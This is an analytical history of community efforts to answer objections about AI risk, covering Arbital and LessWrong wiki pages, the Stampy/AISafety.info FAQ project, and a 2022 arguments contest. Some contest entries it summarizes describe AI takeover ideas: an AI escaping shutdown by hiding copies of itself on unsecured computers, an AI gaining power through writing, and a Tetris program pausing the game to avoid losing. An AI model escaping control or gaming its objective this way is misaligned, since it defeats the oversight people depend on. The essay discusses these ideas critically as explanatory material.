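Christiano's first comment was about readers' votes on how likely the orthogonality thesis was. He was surprised to see 99%, which he called "clearly crazy" if the thesis requires a paperclip maximizer to be as efficient as any other agent. Yudkowsky replied that he had not said 99% lightly, and worried that they were talking about different things. He counted the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could reach, say, 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any rival with the same resources. Christiano had assumed that the thesis required the gap to shrink towards nothing as the agents became more sophisticated. If 50% efficiency was enough, he would call the thesis "very likely", but still not 99%.

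The vote therefore combined answers to different questions, which nobody could have learned from the number. It also included the vote of the person who wrote the page. It is much weaker evidence of what informed people believed than the few paragraphs in which the two men worked out where they disagreed.

Likes are no better as a guide to belief, and Arbital didn't intend them to be. One claim page responds to people who hope to escape AI risk by moving to another planet, comparing the protection of a space colony to that of a warm scarf. Arbital's *By Likes* list ranks it above the orthogonality thesis. A page called "Mid Term", with the summary "Such great mid-term", ranks above both. On a site this small, a few likes could change a page's rank a lot. *Arbital* (Andreev, 2015), a page that introduces the site, had 25 likes after about 2,600 views. Arbital publicly displayed the names of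 people who liked a page, and at least five of those 25 worked on the project.

The comments did more to improve the pages. Christiano complained that the orthogonality page listed arguments for the thesis but no plausible way it could be false. He supposed he was allowed to add some himself, but the site did not make that feel natural. Someone from the team told him to post each objection as a comment, or to create a new page if he wanted details and a vote. The page later had a section of counterarguments, which included the question of whether the case for orthogonality would equally prove that some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky goes through his arguments one at a time and concedes that the first, from the number of possible minds, gives a sceptic no reason to accept more than a very weak version of the thesis.

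Another reader pointed out that the page misused the philosophical term "moral internalism". The text now distinguishes the usual meaning from the one Yudkowsky is attacking, probably because of that comment. The page also includes a paraphrase of Christiano's doubts, with the caveat "if we're quoting him correctly". Readers could therefore influence a page, but usually through its author, who decided how to word their points.

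One sceptic in the comments suspected that people defend a true but useless form of the thesis, then rely on a useful but implausible one. The sceptic argued that the number of possible minds seems to support minds with circular preferences too, yet defenders of the thesis exclude those. Yudkowsky answered that the later arguments on the page are stronger. In one of them, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he doesn't want people to die, and a paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to give up paperclips. The sceptic was not satisfied, and replied that this shows why an agent would try to keep its goals, but not that it could become arbitrarily powerful while keeping them. That seems right, and the pill argument alone can't support the strong form of the thesis.

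### Corporations as an objection

Some people say that corporations are already superintelligences. They may conclude that AI will be no more dangerous than companies, or that companies are the real danger. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* responds by going through a list of abilities and assessing which ones corporations have.

Companies do very well at work they can divide among many people, but much worse at work they can't. No single engineer at Boeing could design an airliner as good as the company's best. But a company the size of Microsoft that had to play Go in 2010 would have picked its strongest player and performed at about that level. Corporate strategy, on this account, is more like Go than aircraft design, and outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a company is following. Companies also think no faster than their staff and seldom improve how they reason.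 Very few even run internal prediction markets, where employees bet on what will happen.

The page also gives human staff as a reason to think companies are less dangerous than a paperclip maximizer. Tobacco companies have done great harm, but their employees would still object to being turned into paperclips. A manager who had a rival's chief executive murdered would face prison, while much of the benefit would go to the company. A paperclip maximizer could run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, act faster than people can react, and take everyone's atoms without such scruples.

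This reply is effective against the literal claim that a corporation is a superintelligence. It is less effective against someone who doubts the AI risk argument, because several of the differences it lists are claims that proponents of the argument have to establish. The page contrasts real companies with an imaginary machine that may rapidly overcome its rivals and is "actually motivated" to kill everybody, and a sceptic can accept that contrast and still ask why anyone should expect such a machine.

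The page's tone may not help either. It describes anyone who accepts that the differences are relevant but still uses the analogy as committing the "noncentral fallacy" or playing "reference class tennis", and it says a person who calls corporations the real danger may be "derailing". AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* begins by granting that they are, in a limited sense, which is probably a better way to start with someone who has just made the comparison.

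### The move to LessWrong

By 2025, nobody could register or log in on Arbital, and its pages loaded slowly or not at all. In February that year, the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to copy the public pages and many of the features into LessWrong's wiki. The wiki already had some of the text, as its *Orthogonality Thesis* page used Arbital's wording in May 2024.

Lenses also moved to LessWrong. Arbital had mainly wanted them to give different readers different explanations. A comment under the announcement, apparently from the team, describes a new use for them, which is to help with the problem of deciding which edits a wiki should accept. Someone who rewrites a whole Wikipedia page can expect the previous editor to ask for the old version back. On LessWrong, that person can write a new lens instead and leave the old text alone. The site sorts lenses by how many people like them, so a better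 one can eventually rank first.

This matters for objections because the team also set a "substantially higher bar" for edits to the best imported pages, especially those in a single author's voice. The rule protects good writing. It also fits a distinction made by a commenter on Arbital between pages that explain familiar ideas, such as most of the mathematics, and pages on AI safety that are themselves the original source. An editor can check an account of Bayes' rule against a textbook but has no such source for Yudkowsky's reply. However, somebody who finds a hole in the reply, such as the missing part on competition, can't easily fix it in place. They would have to write a rival lens, which is much more work.

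In principle, readers could also comment. Under the announcement, one reader wanted to argue with Yudkowsky's reply, but the comment button made the article disappear and offered a space to "ask questions and propose changes". The reader was told that the wording should change, but that comments should stay less prominent on wiki pages than on posts because many of them would be out of date. In November 2025 the page with Yudkowsky's reply had one comment.

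### How the ranking works

According to the announcement, likes determine the order of pages on LessWrong's Concepts page, its index of wiki pages. A like has the same weight as the user's strong vote, which is larger for users with more karma. It gives the page's author no karma, and everyone can see who left it. A lens's score is the sum of the weights of its likes, and a page's score is the highest among its lenses, including the main text.

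In the announcement's example, the main text of Page A has 30 points and one of its lenses has 50, while Page B has 40. Page A counts as 50, its highest score, and appears above Page B. If the team had used only the main text, Page B would be first, and if it had averaged Page A's two versions, the pages would tie at 40. Adding a lens can therefore raise a page's score but never lower it, even if the lens is bad. However, the link still goes to Page A, where a visitor may have to find the better version among the tabs.

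A reader soon questioned the results. The page "Rationality Quotes" had 136 posts filed under it but no likes, so it was hard to find. The reader suggested scoring pages by (k + 10) × (t + 10), where k is the number of points from likes and t the number of posts. "Rationality Quotes" would then get 10 × 146 = 1,460, ahead of a page with 50 points and no posts, which would get 60 × 10 = 600. The person who replied preferred to rely on people's judgement. They said that they and Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, had gone through the pages together and contributed much of the score so far. The person replying had not seen "Rationality Quotes" as a page to promote.

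It was reasonable for two knowledgeable people to sort a new index, but the early ranking reflected their taste while looking like the result of a vote. With more voters, the ranking measures which pages established LessWrong members think deserve attention. Likes don't measure how often people raise an objection, or whether sceptics who read the reply found it convincing. Sceptics can vote, but most people who need an answer to a common objection have little karma or no account. An excellent reply for these readers could still rank low because the members who vote stopped needing it years ago.

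LessWrong staff also selected about twenty pages by hand, which makes it clearer to a newcomer what they are getting. They chose the pages that seemed most engaging and valuable to them, then ordered these by their own taste and by feedback from paid test readers, while trying to put prerequisites first. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the order. The test readers are an improvement on likes, since they were at least asked to read the pages and report back. But the first tier is for pages that make "a good reading experience", whether or not they settle an objection. Of its nineteen pages, only the one on corporations is mainly a reply to an objection about AI risk. The reply about instrumental goals is in the second tier, for pages that are less accessible or of less general interest.

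It was still there in October 2026. As of late 2025, LessWrong's copy of the reply had not changed since 27 November 2017. The likes don't determine the order every reader sees, because GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the site, listed LessWrong concepts alphabetically in August 2026, with the number of posts beside each.

The debate has changed more than the text. The orthogonality page describes mathematical work "as of early 2017". As of September 2025, Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* on the AI Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment research, still listed the month of the import as its last update. AISafety.info's *What is the orthogonality thesis?* lists later critics. Beren Millidge claims that the strong form is false for modern deep learning, and Nora Belrose claims that the thesis is trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on how one reads it. Belrose's complaint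 resembles the sceptic's in Arbital's comments. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, the page doesn't adequately explain why Gandhi refuses the pill.

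## Stampy, 2020–2023: from YouTube comments to edited answers

Arbital's team built a feature for collecting readers' questions before it had readers, whereas Robert Miles already had more questions than he had time to answer well. Viewers left them under his YouTube videos about AI safety, some of which had close to a million views by 2021. He set up a bot called Stampy to pass the questions to volunteers, and the resulting collection of answers became AISafety.info.

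### Questions from YouTube viewers

Secondary accounts date the bot to September 2020, which roughly fits a team member's statement in early 2023 that they had been building towards their platform for three years. Miles himself described the bot in *AI Safety and Solutions*, a May 2021 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast. He had recently opened a Discord chat server and had so far admitted only the hundred or so people who funded him through Patreon.

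The channel was doing fairly well, but Miles saw no obvious next step for interested viewers. They enjoyed a video, perhaps talked about it, and went on with their lives. He wanted to give them a better place to talk to each other than YouTube's comment section, where he thought it was hard to keep track of conversations. Some members of the server soon started projects together.

Every few hours the bot posted a viewer's question in a Discord channel. Members with varying levels of expertise discussed it and agreed on an answer, which the bot could then post as a reply on YouTube. These replies were semi-official, so Miles wanted some assurance of their quality. He set the bot to post an answer only after members had put enough stamps, a kind of small icon, on it. The stamps and the bot's name refer to an imaginary stamp-collecting machine in an old video, similar to the paperclip maximizer.

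A stamp's value depended on the score of the member who gave it, and members raised their scores by earning stamps for their own answers. Google's original PageRank algorithm ranked websites in a similarly circular way, since a link from a highly ranked site counted for more. Although the scoring was circular, it amounted to a set of linear equations. Miles fixed his own score at one and had software solve for everyone else's.

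He didn't give the exact formula, but a simplified version with invented numbers shows how such a system works. Suppose that each stamp is worth a tenth of the score of the person who gives it. Miles has stamped four of Ann's answers, Ben has stamped five of hers, and Ann has stamped four of his. If A and B are Ann's and Ben's scores, then:

- A = 0.1 × (4 × 1 + 5 × B) = 0.4 + 0.5B
- B = 0.1 × (4 × A) = 0.4A

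The solution is A = 0.5 and B = 0.2. Miles has never stamped anything by Ben, but Ben has some influence because Ann has stamped his answers and Miles has stamped hers. If Miles withdrew his four stamps, both scores would fall to zero, even though Ann and Ben had given each other nine.

Miles wasn't sure he needed to fix his own score, but he did so because it was his channel and he wanted the bot to follow his idea of a good answer. In the simplified version he does need to fix it, because otherwise everyone would score zero. PageRank avoids this by fixing the total of all scores instead.

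Arbital's team had left karma until last, but Miles had a working system when his server had about a hundred members. This let other people answer under his videos without his approving each reply, but all influence on the server came from Miles or from people whose answers he and his favourites approved of. Viewers who asked questions could not stamp the answers without joining the server. Stamps therefore reflected the opinions of people already interested in AI safety. They were probably a decent check on whether an answer was accurate, but a weaker one on whether it would satisfy someone who doubted the AI risk argument.

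### Volunteers and public question threads

The volunteers kept their questions and answers on a wiki. *Student project for engaging with AI alignment*, a post on the EA Forum, reports a trial in which four students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, all very new to AI, wrote entries for three hours a week over six weeks, or about 72 hours in total. The students found this more engaging than studying without a purpose, and the developers thought of new features after seeing how people used the software. The post concludes that anyone willing to learn could do the same. That may be right about learning, but the trial assessed how the students felt about the work, not whether their answers were correct. Beginners often know what confuses other beginners, but they can't easily tell when a standard reply is flawed.

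The team also looked for questions on the forums. In June 2022 a LessWrong member opened a thread that allowed all "dumb questions", which drew 526 comments. The Stampy team then began its own series, *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, which it planned to run monthly. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can act across a wide range of tasks instead of only one. The organisers told people they needed no background and didn't have to search for an answer before asking, and they asked readers to think very carefully before downvoting a question. A later edition added a form for anonymous questions.

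These threads also supplied questions and answers for Stampy's wiki. The organisers warned people of this and asked them to post only if they were happy with it. In an early edition, they encouraged anyone who saw a good answer in the thread to add it to Stampy. They recommended linking to the "canonical answer on Stampy" if one existed, and otherwise writing slightly more than the question required, so that the reply would also cover similar questions.

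Some exchanges suited this plan. Someone asked why companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind have safety teams but don't slow down until alignment has made more progress. A forum user answered that the companies' leaders either mistakenly believe the benefits outweigh the risk or fear losing the race to competitors who care less about safety. An editor could turn that answer into an FAQ entry in a few minutes, although a fair entry would have to give reasons for calling the belief mistaken.

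Others were harder to use. One person asked why alignment researchers consider only human values when animals have interests too. Several people replied that the hard part is getting an AI to adopt any chosen values at all, and that this is about equally hard whichever values are chosen. The questioner didn't believe this, because people and animals constantly come into conflict over incompatible wants. Someone then brought up Harsanyi's theorem, under which there is a single correct way to combine many individuals' preferences, given certain assumptions about rationality. The questioner answered that real people don't meet those assumptions, and would no more accept the result than they would dissolve their countries and give the United Nations unlimited power.

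Miles joined the discussion and argued that one human being is already "a barely coherent mess of conflicting wants and goals", so an AI that could serve one person properly would have overcome most of the difficulties of serving many. The questioner guessed that the figure was less than 20%, and added that a great many people would happily use such an AI to harm others. The questioner said they were new to alignment but moderately familiar with the literature, and disagreed with some of its key assumptions, so explaining the standard view again would not have settled the matter. A fair summary would have to report that the disagreement was unresolved, which a format that pairs each question with one answer tends to hide.

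On LessWrong the questions ranged from an advanced one, *Why do people keep saying we should maximize log(odds) instead of odds*, to why the field concentrates on aligning AGI instead of slowing down technology in general. The person who asked the second question feared that more modest AI could help someone invent a cheap atomic bomb anyway. In another edition, a participant proposed a reason to doubt instrumental convergence: gaining power takes time and makes a plan more uncertain, so an AI might often do better by pursuing its goal directly.

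In the same edition, one person wrote that they could read one article and conclude that "we're all going to die", then read another and decide that everything was fine, and that they lacked the expertise to judge between them. They wanted an accessible account of where the two sides begin to diverge and why. An objection database can't easily provide this, because objections with replies from one side show only where that side thinks the other goes wrong.

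The team also asked to reuse answers from existing FAQs. When people from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2022 contest, posted their own FAQ, someone from Stampy asked in a comment whether the project could incorporate it, "perhaps with some modification". The commenter thought the answers were really nice and would help people curious about the topic. Reusing answers takes less work than writing new ones, and there were plenty of FAQs on AI risk by then. But it also means adopting another organisation's choice of which questions deserve an answer, and readers who see the same reply in two places may mistake it for independent agreement.

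### How a question became a published answer

By 2023, volunteers and paid editors were writing the answers in Google Docs, and the website displayed the finished ones. Suppose a visitor thinks autonomous weapons are the real danger from AI, a view the team responded to in May of that year, and types this into the site's search box. The search compares meanings as well as words, so it can find an existing entry that is worded differently. If no published answer fits, the visitor clicks "I'm asking something else", sees any unfinished drafts on the subject, and can request an answer.

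This search was the main protection against duplicates, at least for questions submitted through the website. Volunteers themselves had to bring in questions from the forums, and a writer with an entirely new question first had to ask on Discord whether it suited the site.

Under AISafety.info's guide to a June 2023 writing event, a writer claims a question by commenting on its document and registering in a shared table. If the document already has an old draft, the writer can start again and move the old text below a line marked "Scratchpad". The answer should usually be a few paragraphs long, with links to other material. A language model may write the first draft, as long as the writer labels it and takes responsibility for anything the model has made up. During the event, one main author normally had the final say on each article, and everyone else could comment or suggest changes.

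The writer then asked for comments on Discord by tagging @feedback, a group anyone could volunteer to join. A writer who had received a lot of feedback and felt highly confident in the answer tagged @reviewer, and the reviewers considered it for publication. Once the answer was on the site, any reader could click an edit button to open the document and leave a comment or suggestion for the editors. Regular contributors could earn the right to edit every document directly.

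A sceptic who found a mistake could therefore point to the exact sentence without a forum account or karma. This was much easier than writing a rival lens on LessWrong, but the editors still decided whether the sceptic was right.

Writers at the event chose which questions to work on, and neither votes nor the number of people asking fixed the order. They could pick from a short list of suggestions, take any unfinished entry from the full list, or propose their own question, and the organisers encouraged them to write about subjects they knew well. In the spring of 2023, editors promised that somebody would get to work on any question a visitor requested, however basic. But hundreds of answers were still in draft that October, so a question that interested a writer presumably had a better chance of being answered than one that merely came up often. Stamps also had a smaller role than before.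 In 2021 they had determined which answers the bot posted, while in 2023 the team used them partly to see who gave other writers helpful feedback.

The team's update for May 2023, *Stampy's AI Safety Info* (2023), lists twenty new answers, apart from a set of pages on how to help with AI safety. Five of the answers reply to objections. Three of these ask whether the real concern is instead bias, autonomous weapons, or misuse by terrorists. Another asks whether worrying about AI is a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss overrides every ordinary consideration. The fifth asks whether it is immoral to control AIs and impose our values on them. Most of the other fifteen explain terms, techniques or proposals, such as imitation learning and an international treaty, so Stampy was becoming a reference work that covered objections among other topics.

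### Paying people to write

Stampy's team began to pay writers in early 2023, when it announced the AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship. Distillation means rewriting existing research or discussion as a shorter and clearer explanation. Up to five fellows would each receive $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing, a maximum of $37,500 in total. Rick Schwall of the funder Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens had approached the team and paid for the programme.

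To apply, people had to work on the site until 6 March and then submit a form with links to their contributions. The team wanted fellows who wrote good questions and answers, gave other writers useful feedback, and helped in other ways, such as organising sessions or introducing new volunteers to the work. This process let the team judge applicants by their work rather than by what they said they would write, but it also meant that some would do several weeks of unpaid work and get no fellowship.

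In a comment on the announcement, someone asked whether the 2022 contests for arguments and public materials about AI safety had inspired the scheme. A team member said no, adding that, to their knowledge, those contests had no clear outlet for submissions. Stampy had a website for its answers and, through Miles, could send many people there once the content was good enough.

A second fellowship with at least five places ran from 3 July to 2 October 2023. *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* invited applicants to write and edit together over a weekend in June, at an event run jointly with the research organisation Apart Research. Four prizes ranged from $100 to $1,000, and one other serious entrant, picked at random, would win $200. Participants also ranked the people who had helped them most, and anyone who had been useful to others could apply for the fellowship without submitting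 an article.

That arrangement gave writers much of what Qiaochu Yuan had found missing on Arbital. A Stampy writer could choose a question someone had already asked, and colleagues in the same chat channel would read the draft that day or soon after. The fellows also earned a salary, so the results don't show how well Stampy would have done if its writers had had colleagues but no pay.

### The sober twin and the soft launch

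People who saw the early site warned the team that serious people would not take a cartoonish bot obsessed with stamps seriously enough. The team built a more professional-looking version, at first under the name Alignment.Wiki, and later moved it to aisafety.info. By the spring of 2023 the professional version had become the main one, and the editors described Stampy as its "more playful clone". Both sites showed the same answers. This took far less work than Arbital's lenses, which needed a new text for each kind of reader, but it changed only the first impression and did not make difficult explanations any easier to understand.

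On 5 October 2023 the team announced the site on LessWrong and the EA Forum in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* (2023). The site had 280 live answers and hundreds more in draft. The team said it was for a range of readers, including newcomers, people with objections, and people looking for research to do. They planned a full launch through Miles's YouTube channel once they were confident in the site's quality.

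The post asked above all for factual and logical errors, especially ones that were hard to notice, and then for missing information. It also invited experts to advise on their own subjects. Several of the comments concerned other things:

- One person, who claimed no expertise in AI, tried the section for newcomers and stumbled over its opening claim that AI systems had become increasingly capable. Capable of what, the reader asked, and how would they reach superhuman skill? The reader thought that people without the basics would give up at the mention of human extinction.
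- Another found the layout confusing. Clicking on a question opened its answer and brought up related questions on the same page, but closing it did not remove them, so the page grew more and more cluttered.
- A third had once planned something similar, but as a questionnaire that would guide people through the concerns and points of debate.

The team accepted most of this. It said that an overview has to balance gaps in its reasoning against length and breadth, but agreed that a little more text would help in the opening. The criticism matters because nearly everyone on the forums already knows the argument, which makes them a poor place to test an introduction, and one outside reader found a serious problem in the first sentences. Others may have reported factual errors in the documents themselves, as the post had asked them to.

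The complaints about the layout also reflect the project's funding, which had gone to writing rather than development. *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, AISafety.info's application on the funding website Manifund, lists two grants for writing fellowships: about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens and about $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which had also supported Miles's videos. Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for another fellowship but had not accepted a larger request to fund the developers, who were still volunteers. An application to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, was pending.

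When someone on Manifund asked about traffic, Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, said the site had had 15,000 unique visitors in the previous 30 days, not counting the soft launch. That is an average of at least 500 a day, compared with the 50 to 200 a day that Andreev remembered for Arbital. Kaas thought this was little guide to longer-term traffic, because the team had hardly promoted the site yet. The figure doesn't show how many visitors had an objection, or whether an answer changed anyone's mind.

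The application also covers how the project might fail. The site might never be good enough for a full launch, or it might not attract enough readers to be worth its cost. The team also considered that spreading views common in the AI safety community might do harm. Those views might be wrong, or readers might become convinced that AI will be enormously powerful but not that it is hard to align.

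## The 2022 contest for short arguments and the tests of whether they persuade

In April 2022, the Center for AI Safety offered $20,000 in prizes for short arguments that AI safety matters. It wanted to reach people who hadn't asked about the subject, whereas Stampy's volunteers wrote for people who had already asked a question. Some forum members objected that the contest paid for only one side of the argument, but it drew hundreds of entries.

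### The rules

The AI Safety Arguments Competition accepted paragraphs and one-liners. Paragraphs could be any length and had to explain intuitively and compellingly how AI might threaten humanity's existence. One-liners could have at most 25 words and could be slogans instead of full sentences. Either kind of entry could correct a misconception instead of arguing for the risk directly. The organisers did not want arguments for particular technical approaches to safety.

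Each entry had to suit at least one of three audiences described on the contest's website. Policymakers may lack a technical background and think mainly about effects on society and useful policies. Technology executives know the latest products but not exactly how they work, and will ask what an argument means for the projects they fund and the people they hire. Machine learning researchers understand the technology, and may have heard about existential risk before without acting on it. The organisers expected that a single argument for all three would be hard to write.

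People could enter by posting comments on LessWrong or the EA Forum, one entry per comment and as many as they liked. In LessWrong's *AI Safety Public Materials*, an index of posts meant for outsiders, the announcement is dated 26 April and has 518 comments. The contest closed on 27 May. Its other main rules were:

- Entrants could submit somebody else's words if they cited the source, and the organisers might pay the original author too.
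- If two entries were extremely similar, the earlier one would normally get the credit.
- Anyone who accepted a prize agreed to put the entry in the public domain.
- The organisers would judge entries on effectiveness and on "epistemic soundness", roughly whether the facts and reasoning hold up. No entry could be misleading.

The rules on borrowing and on the public domain are hard to reconcile, since someone who copies a passage from a living author's book has no right to place it in the public domain. Borrowing also made it very easy to enter. The prize money averaged about $25 for each of the roughly 800 entries, so a person who copied forty passages of average quality in an afternoon could expect about $1,000, less whatever went to the original authors.

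An argument can also be effective without being sound. One of the organisers' sample one-liners quotes Vladimir Putin as saying that whoever leads in AI will become "the ruler of the world". The quotation is striking and makes AI sound important, but a policymaker could easily conclude from it that their own country should hurry to develop AI.

### Analogies and real cases

At least a dozen entries compare people to ants, usually to show that a powerful AI could destroy us without malice. One entrant took Yudkowsky's line that an AI neither hates nor loves you but can use your atoms for something else, and compared us to an ant colony that trusts property developers to preserve its nest. The entrant suspected that the ant comparison came from another source. A second person thought of a documentary with Elon Musk, and a quotation turned up in which Musk said that people who build a road through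 an anthill don't hate ants.

This explains indifference well, but it gives no reason to expect that AI will ever be as far above us as we are above ants, and it ignores that ants did not make us. A longer entry fixes the second fault by having ants invent human beings. The ants tell the humans to make lots of food and, as a precaution, forbid them to use anteaters. The humans start a farm and drown the colony when they water the crops. This is much closer to the AI risk argument, in which designers choose a sensible goal, guard against the dangers they can think of, and miss another. It still assumes that the humans care only about the instruction, and a sceptic would probably object that they could have worked out that the ants wanted to live.

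Other analogies are about control. One entrant asks how long a group of preschoolers could keep you locked up, and another compares fighting a hostile AI to playing your first game of chess against a grandmaster. Both analogies are quick to understand and assume a large gap in ability.

Some entrants used real cases instead. In one, a program that had learned to play Tetris paused the game when it was about to lose, to avoid losing. In another, researchers took an AI for finding less toxic drug compounds and retrained it to find toxic ones. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The second case may alarm a policymaker more, but it supports a concern about misuse, because the AI did what people had asked. The Tetris case is trivial by comparison, but it better illustrates the AI risk argument because the program did something its programmer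 had not intended. Readers can also look up both cases, unlike a prediction about how an AI would treat an anthill.

An entry about a Soviet manufacturer describes the same problem without computers. The company could have made more efficient machines for vulcanising rubber but didn't, because it was paid by the pound and the new machines were lighter. Anticipating the objection that this only happens in communist economies, the entrant replied that capitalist ones have very similar problems. An executive who has watched employees chase a badly chosen target may find this easier to believe than any argument about superintelligence.

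### Quotations from the same few people

Many entrants submitted quotations. About thirty of the LessWrong entries come from a paper that Yudkowsky wrote around 2006, and five more come from MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. Entrants also repeatedly quoted Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, the philosopher Toby Ord, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described a machine that could design better machines. One entrant who submitted Good's passage noted that Good was dead and claimed no part of Good's share of the prize. Another person recommended the blog Wait But Why as a rich source of one-liners.

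Many entries in this search for new arguments therefore repeated what the community had been reading for years. The rules allowed this, and finding the right two sentences in a long paper is useful work. But dozens of the entries reflect one writer's view of the problem, so the contest drew on a narrower range of views than the number of entries suggests.

Quotation also suits a 25-word limit, since a famous person's reputation can replace some of the argument. One entrant cited the novelist Arthur C. Clarke's law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right. The entrant admitted that Russell was only 60, but said that he was very distinguished and considers superintelligent AI possible. The law would apply equally to a distinguished scientist who considered safe superintelligence possible, so it doesn't support the worry about superintelligent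 AI.

Russell's own "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" is a better one-liner. It sums up the argument from instrumental convergence in eight words, and people who already know the argument will find it memorable. Anyone else would have to reconstruct the argument from the line, and may take it for a joke about robots.

The open thread let people build on each other's work. One entrant had long explained alignment in conversation by saying that most AI research tries to build machines that do what we say, while alignment research tries to build machines that do what we want. The entrant thought this worked for starting a conversation but wasn't sure it worked as a one-liner. Another entrant borrowed the contrast, with credit, and added examples of what goes wrong when a machine does only what we say, such as an AI that reduces deaths by reducing births. The examples make the second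 version longer but clearer.

### Arguments from history

Other popular entries cite an expert who called something impossible shortly before it happened. According to one entrant, the *New York Times* said in 1903 that heavier-than-air flight would take one to ten million years, less than ten weeks before the first such flight. The physicist Ernest Rutherford's remark that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was "talking moonshine" came up at least three times. A more recent version compares progress in AI to February 2020, when most people did not see the pandemic coming despite the signs.

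These examples are a good reply to anyone who says that experts have ruled out advanced AI. They can't show that advanced AI is close, because the entrants picked cases in which the doubters were wrong. A sceptic could make a similar list of technologies, including AI, that enthusiasts promised and never delivered. Yudkowsky concedes this in one of the passages in the thread, where he says that the field's "failed promises" come quickly to mind whenever anybody mentions human-level AI.

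Some entrants asked readers to look back at their own predictions instead. One asked machine learning researchers what they had thought of deep learning in 2017, whether they had predicted what it could do by 2022, and, if not, whether this changed their forecast for 2027. This is a fairer use of history because the entrant doesn't choose the example, and a researcher who did predict the progress can say so. It also lets readers draw their own conclusion, which would probably suit people who know the subject better than the entrant does.

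### Answers to objections

The contest also produced replies to stock objections, including some that the older lists had missed. One entrant answered the suspicion that the subject comes from science fiction by saying that AI's appearance in fiction makes it neither more nor less likely in reality. This reply is short and correct, and it claims no more than the objection requires. To people who distrust the cause because technology billionaires support it, an entrant replied that the sky is blue even if a fool says so. For readers who would rather deal with the harm AI does now, an entrant compared the field to climate science, where some researchers study existing storms and deserts while others study the future collapse of ice shelves.

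One entrant answered the objection that advanced AI is too far away by pointing out that we have had nuclear weapons for about 75 years and still haven't worked out what to do about them. The entrant then asked how early people should have begun to prepare if an oracle had told them such weapons were coming. This improves on a bare appeal to caution because it gives a length of time. However, a sceptic could reply that we have survived those 75 years, or that decades of effort without a solution suggest starting early doesn't help much. Two entrants used Russell's version, which is that aliens due in thirty years would matter now. It assumes that we know when the aliens will land, but people who raise the objection usually doubt the date given for advanced AI.

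One of the more original entries addresses people who don't put much weight on the distant future. American agencies compare the costs and benefits of regulations using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. The entrant put it at about $10 million. In a country of 300 million people, a policy that lowered everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in a million would save 300 statistical lives, worth $3 billion. The reasoning doesn't involve future generations, and civil servants already use the method for car safety. Its weak point is the one-in-a-million figure, because nobody knows how to measure such a small effect on the probability of something that has never happened.

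The objection that we can just switch the machine off drew several answers. One, from Wait But Why, is that our plan to unplug a superhuman AI would sound to it like a spider's plan to starve a human by withholding a web. Another is to ask what you would do if some animals put you in a box. Both work only for readers who already accept that the machine will be vastly cleverer than we are.

One entry is aimed at cryptocurrency executives and researchers, who were not among the contest's official audiences. Its author answers the question of why we can't just unplug a troublesome AI by asking why we can't just shut off Bitcoin. Bitcoin has no single off button, and many people would oppose anyone who tried to shut it off.

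This reply requires only that the software runs in many places and that people want to keep it running, whereas the usual reply requires a machine that plans or deceives. Both conditions can hold for AI. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anybody with suitable hardware can keep a copy, and the developer can't recall it. People would defend a system that hospitals, banks or armies depend on, even if it ran in one building. They would have an honest reason to resist a shutdown, since it would do immediate harm while the danger was still in dispute.

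The comparison fails for a model that its developer keeps on its own servers. Bitcoin was designed to have no operator, while a company that runs such a model can stop it at any time. Large models also need far more hardware than a record of payments does, so fewer people could run a stray copy. Bitcoin's supporters have never had to fear that it would kill them, whereas many of an AI's defenders would presumably change sides if it became visibly dangerous. The analogy therefore explains why people might wait too long to use a switch that works. Showing that the switch itself would fail requires another argument, such as the one in a different entry, where an AI with internet access hides millions of copies of itself on unsecured computers around the world. That argument depends on the AI being very capable, an assumption the Bitcoin reply didn't need.

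In reply to people who would keep an AI in a box, one entrant argues that an AI wouldn't need a body to gain power, since famous authors have influenced the world through writing, Stalin ruled by memo, and Bitcoin's anonymous inventor became a billionaire. Stalin's memos worked because other people enforced them, so his example is better evidence that an AI would need human helpers than that it could do without a body.

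### From over 800 entries to about 80

Many of the entries needed checking. One entrant claimed that computers had overtaken people at art, writing and truck driving by 2022. Another gave experts' estimate of the chance of extinction this century as "10-20% (?)". A third wrote that most AI experts think AI is much more likely than climate change to wipe out human life. When a reader doubted this, the entrant traced the claim to an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, followed her link, and found a paper that seemed only to summarise various risks. The entrant agreed that the source of "most" was unclear and suggested that the entry should perhaps express more uncertainty. The same claim appeared as a one-liner for policymakers, attributed to Piper. A short quotation leaves out the original article's qualifications, and most readers will never follow the link.

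Another entry makes a faulty comparison using numbers that look accurate. It cites crowd forecasts of about 5% for an AI catastrophe this century and 2.5% for extinction, then compares the risk to taking a random pill from a pile of 100 in which five are poisonous. A pill that certainly kills you is closer to extinction than to a catastrophe that many people survive, so two or three poisonous pills would be fairer. Most people would still refuse to take one, so the exaggeration is unnecessary.

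Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang (2022) announced the results that August in *$20K in bounties for AI safety public materials*. The Center for AI Safety had received over 800 submissions. Twenty-nine volunteers helped select the best, which the organisation's team then reviewed and fact-checked. If every entry had three readers, each volunteer would have read about 83, a manageable number for short texts. The announcement does not explain how the volunteers scored entries or whether any of them belonged to the three audiences.

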